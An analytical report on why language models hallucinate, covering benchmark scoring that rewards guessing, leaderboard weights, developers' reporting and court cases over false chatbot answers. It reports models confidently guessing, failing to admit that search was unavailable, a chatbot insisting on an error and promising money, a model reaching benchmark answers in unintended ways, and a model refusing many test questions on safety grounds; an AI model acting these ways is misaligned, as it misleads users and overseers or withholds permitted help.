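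### Guessing when the search fails

Kalai and colleagues write that their error analysis also covers models with search and retrieval. When a search is inconclusive, binary grading still rewards a guess.

A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this account. They asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned a little about an obscure item, so a guess has some chance of being right. A search that returns related but inconclusive pages might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

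Better tools weaken the incentive to guess by leaving fewer questions to guess on. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the benchmark has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so there is little room for improvement. Without search, guessing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points. If search left only 5% of questions unanswered and guesses were still right about 9% of the time, guessing would add less than half a point.

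Half a point can still change a ranking when the leading models are close together. Researchers also replace tests that have become too easy, as Fan and colleagues did with HalluHard, and search still fails on many of the new questions. Search therefore reduces the reward for guessing on a given test, but a harder replacement may restore some of it.

Search and checking also differ in how they affect accuracy scores. Search can turn wrong answers and abstentions into correct ones, so adding it can move a developer up a leaderboard under existing rules. A checker that only withholds answers, like Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle, can't raise accuracy, so it would improve a developer's score only if the scoring rules favored abstentions over errors. A checker that sends the model back to search again could raise accuracy by giving it another chance to find the right answer.

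### Who controls each part

A model's developer controls how well it writes queries, reads sources and responds when a tool fails. OpenAI tested how models respond to tool failure by making search unavailable and giving them tasks that would normally require it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deceptive answers. A company building its own product on the model may need to write similar instructions.

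When a developer also provides the search tool, it decides which files the tool can open and whether other people can inspect the results. Fan and colleagues left Gemini out of their search comparison because their checker couldn't open the links that its search service returned. They also didn't test search with the open-weight models, because those models' APIs had no built-in web search. A company that uses one of those models has to add its own search tool.

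The company that builds the product usually chooses the model, the documents it can search and the instructions it receives. Without retraining the model, a hospital, for example, could restrict an assistant to current medical guidelines, add a claim checker, and have the software show "no source found" instead of an answer when a search fails. Whether the hospital is liable for any remaining errors is a separate legal question.

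The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Anh-Hoang and colleagues measured how much a model's hallucination rate varied between prompt styles, and how much the rate for a given prompt varied between models. The median variation was about 8 percentage points between prompts and 6 between models. They tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the figures may not apply to current products. But it is still useful for a company to repeat the comparison, because if rewording the prompt removes most of the errors, the company doesn't need to wait for a better model.

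Users have less control, though they can phrase a question clearly, open the cited pages and, in some products, turn search on or off. Without search, Opus's average hallucination rate on HalluHard was twice as high, but GPT-5-thinking's rate on the LongFact tests was less than one percentage point higher. A user who doesn't know the answer may not know whether search will make much difference to their question, so the company that designs the product can better decide when search should stay on.

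Checking every citation also takes a lot of work. The two annotators who spent around 10 hours on ten HalluHard replies were postgraduate students, and they had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. A patient or a small-business owner is unlikely to do the same. Companies can make checking easier by showing the exact passage behind each claim, so that users read a few lines instead of a whole paper.

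## Whether leaderboards and developers have changed

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the people who run the main benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. Artificial Analysis, which publishes an influential ranking, has since adopted part of this proposal. It launched a test that deducts points for wrong answers, then added it to its overall index, which also includes tests with binary grading. Developers have responded unevenly. Some recent models abstain on nearly every question they can't answer, but the model with the highest score on the new test still answers wrongly more often than it abstains.

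### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. In the announcement, Jackson and colleagues made the same case against accuracy scoring as Kalai and colleagues.

The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using a single OpenAI model to write and revise the questions may favor models from the same family.

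Models answer from memory, with no search tool. The prompt tells them to say so if they don't know, because this is better than answering wrong. The rubric is therefore only partly open, since the prompt states that errors are worse than abstentions but not by how much.

The main score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers add nothing to the score. This amounts to an error penalty of 1, or a confidence threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues built on the penalty for wrong answers that Wei and colleagues proposed when they introduced SimpleQA in 2024.

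Some hedged answers count as abstentions. In one of the grading examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right answer. The model gains no point for this answer, even though a user might find the two names helpful, but it doesn't lose one either.

A program that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third.

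### Its weight in the overall index

A separate hallucination test has little influence if buyers and developers look only at the overall ranking. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in early 2026, a few months after launch. VentureBeat reported the original weights of its two components, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new ones in June, and the current Artificial Analysis methodology gives the latest.

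| Index version | Weight of accuracy | Weight of a low AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (early 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 10% | 5% |

The test's total weight has grown from 12.5% to 15%, but all of the growth went to accuracy. The weight for avoiding hallucinations has fallen to 5%. Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology, also gives it 5% in an index for finance, where an invented figure could be expensive.

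Even a 5% weight on the hallucination rate can be enough to make up for the accuracy a model loses by being more cautious. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience and accuracy on HLE-Diamond each have a 10% weight, so a more cautious version of a model that loses 5 points on both loses 1 point on the overall index. It regains that point if its AA hallucination rate falls by 20 points, and gains overall if the rate falls further. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone, a lower hallucination rate would not make up for the lost accuracy.

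In June, Claude Opus 4.8 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 on the index, 56 to 55. At the weights then in use, GPT-5.5 could have closed that gap by lowering its AA hallucination rate by 25 points without losing accuracy.

Other tests from Artificial Analysis treat errors more strictly than before, but don't reward abstention. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages padding an otherwise complete document with invented details. But a model with low confidence that it can do the task still loses no points by trying, because failing and abstaining both score 0. The legal test isn't part of the overall index.

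AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15% of the index, lets a model abandon a task, but its instructions limit this to impossible tasks and forbid using it "to escape difficulty". This rule may be sensible for office work, where a rough draft is often better than nothing, but it doesn't ask a model to stop when its answer is probably wrong.

### Results before and after version 1.1

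In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones, reducing the total from 6,000 to 3,000. In August, the company had already moved several grading checks to a newer model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

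The table shows results for five models. Some figures are derived from the published scores. For example, a model with 57% accuracy and a score of 20 must have answered 37% of the questions incorrectly.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | AA hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
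| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (early 2026) | 1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it made far fewer errors than GPT-5, even though its accuracy was 3 points below the highest. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 26%, but its score was below zero because it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly.

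By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on the penalized score, with 33. The Gemini result is the best sign that a developer's models changed in the way the reformers wanted. No Gemini model had accuracy above 56%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have answered at most 23% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro, which led a few months earlier with 13, answered about 41% wrongly. Nearly all of the 20-point improvement therefore came from fewer wrong answers.

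Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared in the results after AA-Omniscience became part of the overall index, which fits the theory that scoring rules shape models. But the timing is weak evidence of causation, because Google could have had other reasons to reduce hallucinations.

OpenAI's results don't show the same trend. The AA hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1 and 86% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5, because it answered more of them correctly. When it didn't produce the correct answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

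### Knowledge and caution at the top

Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 on both accuracy and the penalized score. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, and more than half of those failures were wrong answers. A model can therefore top a ranking that penalizes errors by answering many questions correctly, even if it seldom abstains on the rest.

This doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 guesses recklessly. Of its answers graded right or wrong, about 87% were right, far above the 50% threshold that the score implies. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 91 questions with an average confidence of 87% would also get about 12 wrong. The AA hallucination rate counts an error made at 90% confidence the same as a blind guess, so it can't show which kind of error Fable 5.2 made.

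Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious, with an AA hallucination rate of about 4%. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, which it can achieve by abstaining on nearly every question it can't answer, however many those are. But Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

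That figure allows a rough comparison. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different reasoning settings. The lowest of these scores is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't score higher than that. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must be between 45% and about 66%, and its error rate between 1% and 2% of all questions. Fable 5.2 makes roughly five to eight times as many errors but gives at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions.

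Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. Fable 5.2 is ahead with a penalty of 1, but with a penalty of 9 the same answers would give it −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24. Ravikumar's proposal to publish results at several penalties would show this, but Artificial Analysis uses only one.

The overall index has a different problem because it can reward a model for withholding correct answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly. Its AA hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57.1%. If it withheld one correct answer, the rate would fall to 12 out of 22, or 54.5%. The model would lose 0.10 index points for accuracy and gain 0.13 for the lower rate, though its users would be worse off. Withholding a correct answer always lowers the penalized score, so Artificial Analysis could fix the problem by using that score in the index.

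The AA hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Voss describes the 4.2% as the rate of hallucination "on factual questions", as if it were a share of all of them. The article makes the same mistake with a 22% rate for a Grok model, taken from Stanford University's AI Index. The test seems to be gaining influence, since Stanford's report used it, but readers may misjudge how often these models are wrong.

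### What developers measure and advertise

Developers can also penalize errors when they score their own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a "net score", the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. This ranks abstentions below correct answers and above wrong ones, as OpenAI's Model Spec does. The AA-Omniscience score uses the same calculation.

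On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult factual questions, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong the other 27%, for a net score of about 33. Like Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, it was wrong more often than it was unsure.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. It therefore ranks above Mythos 5 on accuracy but slightly below it on net score. Publishing the net score lets outsiders see this trade-off, but it doesn't stop a developer from making its next model less cautious.

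Anthropic's other system cards also describe uneven progress. Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic measures errors, abstentions and correct answers separately, but this evidently did not prevent it from training a model that sometimes presents uncertain answers as certain.

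Most customers are more likely to see a model's launch announcement than its system card, which is a long technical document. In June 2026, Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5 by citing its ability to migrate a 50-million-line codebase in a day, the highest score among leading models on the coding test FrontierCode, and the highest score of any model on a finance test. Customers pay for these abilities, so it makes sense that Anthropic advertised the results it expected to attract buyers.

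Companies seem to care about even small differences in these results. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra after announcing the model on 3 September. Some of the new figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for Anthropic's models. These changes don't prove that developers choose models by benchmark score.

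### Independent tests of chatbots

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer from its training alone, but most people use products that can also search the web. Several organizations outside the AI industry have begun testing those products on questions that matter to the public.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact set out its plans in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The benchmark puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day and scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, so a suitably hedged answer can score higher than a confident one.

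The charity Full Fact has published the first results of its chatbot testing in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. After ten weeks of testing, its staff had manually assessed chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model could make either mistake while highly confident and citing a real source, so a penalty for guessing might not prevent it.

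Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of four popular chatbots with 3,136 prompts and reports that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw. The flaws include partisan bias and citations of foreign state-controlled media, so the figure isn't a hallucination rate. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, hopes that poor results will lead developers to give news the same priority as mathematics and coding, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

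Britain's Open Data Institute has built CitizenQuery-UK to test models that governments might use in public services. It is releasing the code and questions so that others can run the test. A government department could use the results to decide which model to buy, which would give developers a reason to care about their scores even if no general leaderboard adopted the test.

These projects can reveal errors that a memory test would miss, but so far they are small or new. Full Fact's 22 questions are enough to find recurring problems, but too few for a precise ranking. The projects' influence will depend on whether buyers, journalists and developers take notice of the results.

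### Can one developer move first?

The case for changing the main benchmarks depends on a coordination problem. Developers might all be better off if every model abstained when unsure, but if only one developer's model abstains, it scores lower on accuracy and therefore ranks below competitors' models that keep guessing.

Claude Fable 5's results show how far a model can drop on a leaderboard by declining to answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI first ran the model with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for any question it refused. With the fallback, it reached 93.18% accuracy on GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, accuracy fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th.

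Fable 5 refused those questions for safety reasons, not because it didn't know the answers. Binary grading treats the two kinds of refusal alike, but a model that abstained only when unsure would usually lose much less accuracy, because many of its guesses would have been wrong anyway. A strong model can also score well despite some refusals. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still got the highest score recorded at the time, 53%.

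Anthropic's earlier models are evidence against a strong version of the coordination argument. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude models had the three lowest AA hallucination rates: 4.5 Haiku at 26%, and 4.5 Sonnet and 4.1 Opus at 48% each. Anthropic had built them before the test existed, so it didn't need a new leaderboard to make its models relatively cautious. Claude 4.1 Opus was only 3 points behind the leaders on accuracy.

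Claude also had the lowest error rate in an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims in the news. Falsehoods appeared in 10% of Claude's answers (Euronews, 2025), compared with an average of 35% across the chatbots (NewsGuard, *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report*, 2025). The audit tests whether a chatbot repeats a falsehood that is already circulating, not whether it abstains when it should, so it supports the AA-Omniscience results only indirectly.

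But the same audit shows that the industry can also get worse. The average rate of false claims had risen from 18% a year earlier. Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 46%, and NewsGuard's report doesn't explain why. One company can choose caution without a general reform, but its competitors don't have to follow, and even its own later models could be less cautious.

The coordination argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about the pressure on developers than about what they can do. Accuracy rankings put cautious models at a disadvantage, but a developer may still decide that caution is worth a lower ranking. Other pressures, including the risk of being sued over a false answer, can also encourage caution.

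### Would users accept more abstention?

Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that developers might still let their models guess even if every leaderboard changed, because users dislike assistants that say "I don't know" and measuring uncertainty requires extra computation.

Reward models trained on human preferences score confident answers higher, which is some indirect evidence that people prefer them. But a rater who compares two answers for a few minutes doesn't face the consequences of a wrong one. A customer who has acted on an invented figure may value confidence less afterward.

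Users would also see far fewer abstentions than benchmark results suggest. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered, which would be intolerable in an everyday assistant, but its questions are unusually obscure and the model had no search tool. Most people ask easier questions, and a search can answer many of the harder ones.

Anthropic's commercial success is another reason to doubt that caution drives customers away. VentureBeat reports that investments by Microsoft and Nvidia raised the company's valuation to about $350 billion around the time its models had some of the lowest AA hallucination rates. Investors had many other reasons to invest, so this shows only that relatively cautious models didn't prevent Anthropic from growing. Any company with a large chat product could run a better test by giving similar groups of customers the same assistant with different confidence thresholds,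 then measuring how many in each group kept using it.

Buyers probably differ in how much a wrong answer matters to them. VentureBeat argues that a model that is often accurate but hallucinates when unsure is a serious risk in healthcare, finance and law. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party loses little from a bad guess. Xing's objection is much stronger for general chatbots than for products whose users pay for reliability.

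The amount of extra computation depends on the method. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested uses about three model calls instead of one, which would be a large expense for a free service with many millions of users. But a model trained to abstain can do so in a single call, as the TruthRL models did, and most of the extra computation then happens during training.

Results on AA-Omniscience also suggest that caution needn't be expensive. Jackson and colleagues found that models with better scores generally cost more to run, but Claude 4.5 Haiku outscored the substantially more expensive GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In the latest results, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from "high" to "max" increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% but reduced its errors only from about 13% to 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon got its 4% error rate at a medium setting.

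Some customers already pay a lot for small improvements. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that a typical task in its index cost $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8, $0.99 with GPT-5.5 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 on the index and 12 points higher than DeepSeek. A business willing to pay 40 times as much for better work might well accept three calls instead of one for a medical or legal question. But these were long tasks for professional use, so the prices are weak evidence of what users of a free chatbot would accept.

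### Is OpenAI shifting the blame?

OpenAI's part in the original argument for reform invites the charge that the company is blaming other people's tests for its own models' errors.

The charge has some basis. OpenAI controls its own training and releases. Yet in April 2026, seven months after the preprint and despite the ranking in the Model Spec, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly, even though the test's instructions included a statement that admitting ignorance was better. GPT-5.1's rate was 51% on the same version of the test, so OpenAI had already built a more cautious model.

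Developers also make many of the tests. OpenAI created SimpleQA, the medical benchmark HealthBench, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. In June 2026, a test based on GDPval had the largest weight in the Artificial Analysis index, at 20%. Artificial Analysis chose that weight and its own scoring method, so OpenAI didn't control the result. But OpenAI can't reasonably treat benchmarks as something the rest of the field imposes on it.

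However, Kalai and colleagues published results that make OpenAI's models look bad, including an error rate of 77% for o4-mini on SimpleQA. They also don't blame benchmarks for the errors that arise in pretraining. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't sell a competing chatbot, agrees with their diagnosis. It isn't fully independent, because it cites their preprint and its business depends on benchmarks, but it accepted criticism of its own field when it wrote that every major evaluation dataset had made the problem worse.

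If accuracy scores reward guessing, that helps explain why a company might release a model that guesses, but the company is still responsible for that decision. OpenAI could act on its own argument without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Its next launch announcement could open with a score that penalizes wrong answers, with the error and abstention rates beside it.

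## Who answers for errors in law

A court can order someone to pay for a model's false answer or forbid a company to show it again, while a leaderboard can only lower the developer's score. Liability is therefore another incentive, and its effect depends on who bears it. Judges have punished lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings and have held companies responsible for false answers from chatbots on their websites. They disagree more about whether the companies that develop the models are liable.

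### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, and 20 false answers each cost a patient €100, for a total of €2,000. Patients don't know which answers are false, so they would have to check all 10,000. At two minutes per answer and €15 an hour, checking would cost €5,000, more than the harm itself. If the clinic can prevent the errors with a €500 filter, it should pay for the harm they cause. If patients had to bear that loss instead, the errors would continue, because neither side would have a good reason to prevent them.

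A lawyer can check a chatbot's answers more easily than a patient can, because a court filing cites a limited number of cases and the lawyer is trained to look them up. The lawyer should read those cases anyway. A company that deploys a chatbot knows its own prices, policies and staff, and the model's developer doesn't, so the company is better placed to catch errors about them. The developer is best placed to prevent errors that recur across many products, because one change to the model reaches every customer.

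Several parties can often reduce the same risk, and making only one of them pay may leave the others careless. Fining a lawyer for citing cases that a language model invented gives the model's developer a reason to reduce such errors only if lawyers then switch to more reliable tools.

Courts also decide how much care to demand. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability works much like an error penalty on a benchmark because it penalizes every harmful falsehood, whereas negligence leaves the remaining errors unpenalized once a company has taken those precautions.

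### Lawyers who file invented cases

The best-known sanction is from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court for the Southern District of New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for failing as gatekeepers and standing by the fakes, not merely for the original mistake.

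Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, runs the main public database of such cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin doesn't consider that total large, "all things considered". The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 to 376, and the fourth quarter had 117 with more than a month left. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after seeing colleagues punished, and the counts fit either explanation.

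Some penalties are now much harsher than the one in *Mata*. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Another federal judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings. The title of Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* suggests that the attorney was penalized partly for being unapologetic.

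Florida has also put the duty to check into its court rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new requirement to verify that the legal authorities in a filing exist and that the filing cites them accurately. A lawyer can meet this standard without knowing how a model works.

The duty is harder on people who represent themselves, who may lack both legal training and a subscription to a legal database. Courts have treated them unevenly. In May 2023 the Court of Appeal in Western Australia dismissed a self-represented man's appeal, which cited fictitious authorities, but did not fine him. A month later a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees.

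### Companies that deploy a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on 14 February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that customers could claim the reduction after traveling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

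The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably did not use a comparable language model. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and a German court reached a similar result in a case about an AI chatbot.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a beauty clinic managed by two doctors. On 3 April 2025, the clinic's chatbot told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification. When asked again, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists.

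The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the contractor had used only the clinic's own texts, which never made the false claim. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on every point. The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to talk to customers and could sufficiently control. As evidence of that control, they noted that after receiving a warning letter the clinic had switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally and installed a filter for the German word for "specialist".

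The court banned the false titles, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and ordered the clinic to pay €260 for the warning letter. As of June 2026 the judgment was not final, and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees such rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. This approach fits the cheapest-avoider principle, because the clinic knew its doctors' qualifications and could control the chatbot's instructions, while visitors had little reason to doubt its description of its own staff.

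### Developers in the United States and China

*Walters v. OpenAI* tested whether a developer must pay damages for a defamatory hallucination. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it.

On 19 May 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact in the circumstances, which included ChatGPT's warnings about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it was at fault under the stricter test for public figures, and that he had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. The court rejected the idea that releasing a model known to make mistakes is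 negligent in itself, because a developer would then be liable however careful it was.

A Chinese court reasoned in much the same way, according to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 review for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). A chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation.

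The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. An AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind its provider. The court classed the chatbot as a service, which made the provider liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken measures against hallucinations. The student had also shown no actual harm.

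Other US claims could test these defenses on different facts. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. Public figures in US libel cases must generally prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving this "sensational". According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges in a California court that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he can prove that, his case would involve a physical injury, unlike Walters's and the student's.

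### Google in the German courts

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). In January, someone had searched for a company's name with "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and to businesses they had no connection with.

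The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's content. German law usually protects search engines on this ground because they can't investigate every page they list, so they have to act only after somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, since it presents information in new words and a new structure, and this one contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The source listed first, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers.

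Two parts of the judges' reasoning closely match Calabresi's principle. They noted that Google could compare its overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them. They also noted that the publishers couldn't sue those websites, because none of the sites had made the false claim. If Google didn't answer for the claim, there might be nobody else to stop it.

Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The regional court in Aachen has followed the Munich judges. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor at a university hospital. Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. He notified Google on 28 August 2026, but it declined to act, and a lawyer's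 letter in September also failed. On 24 September the court prohibited the statements. It observed that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had simply put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

German courts don't prohibit every disputed answer. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, a regional court in Frankfurt dismissed an application by plastic surgeons on 10 September 2025 because the AI Overview they disputed was "ultimately not false" when read in full. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* adds that the judges left open the possibility of claims under competition law, since a false answer could unfairly obstruct the businesses it describes.

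The German rulings conflict less with the American and Chinese ones than they seem to. Walters and the student sought compensation, while the publishers and the doctor wanted a court to order Google to stop. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, and the Munich and Aachen orders included no compensation. Google also both developed the AI and ran the search engine, so the rulings don't settle who would be responsible if another company had built a search product on Google's model.

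### What warnings did

The cases also differ in what the judges demanded and in how much a warning, or a chance to check the answer, helped the defendant.

| Case | What the court required | Effect of a warning or a chance to check |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Reasonable care | A link to the correct policy did not protect the airline |
| Hamm clinic | No misleading claims to customers | The argument that people know AI makes mistakes failed |
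| Google in Munich | No false statements, regardless of fault | Links to the sources did not protect Google |
| OpenAI in Georgia | Reasonable care, and no actual malice | Warnings helped OpenAI |
| Chatbot provider in Hangzhou | Reasonable precautions | Warnings and safeguards together helped the provider |

Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page that stated the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

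Google told the Munich court that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges compared an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google has since repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

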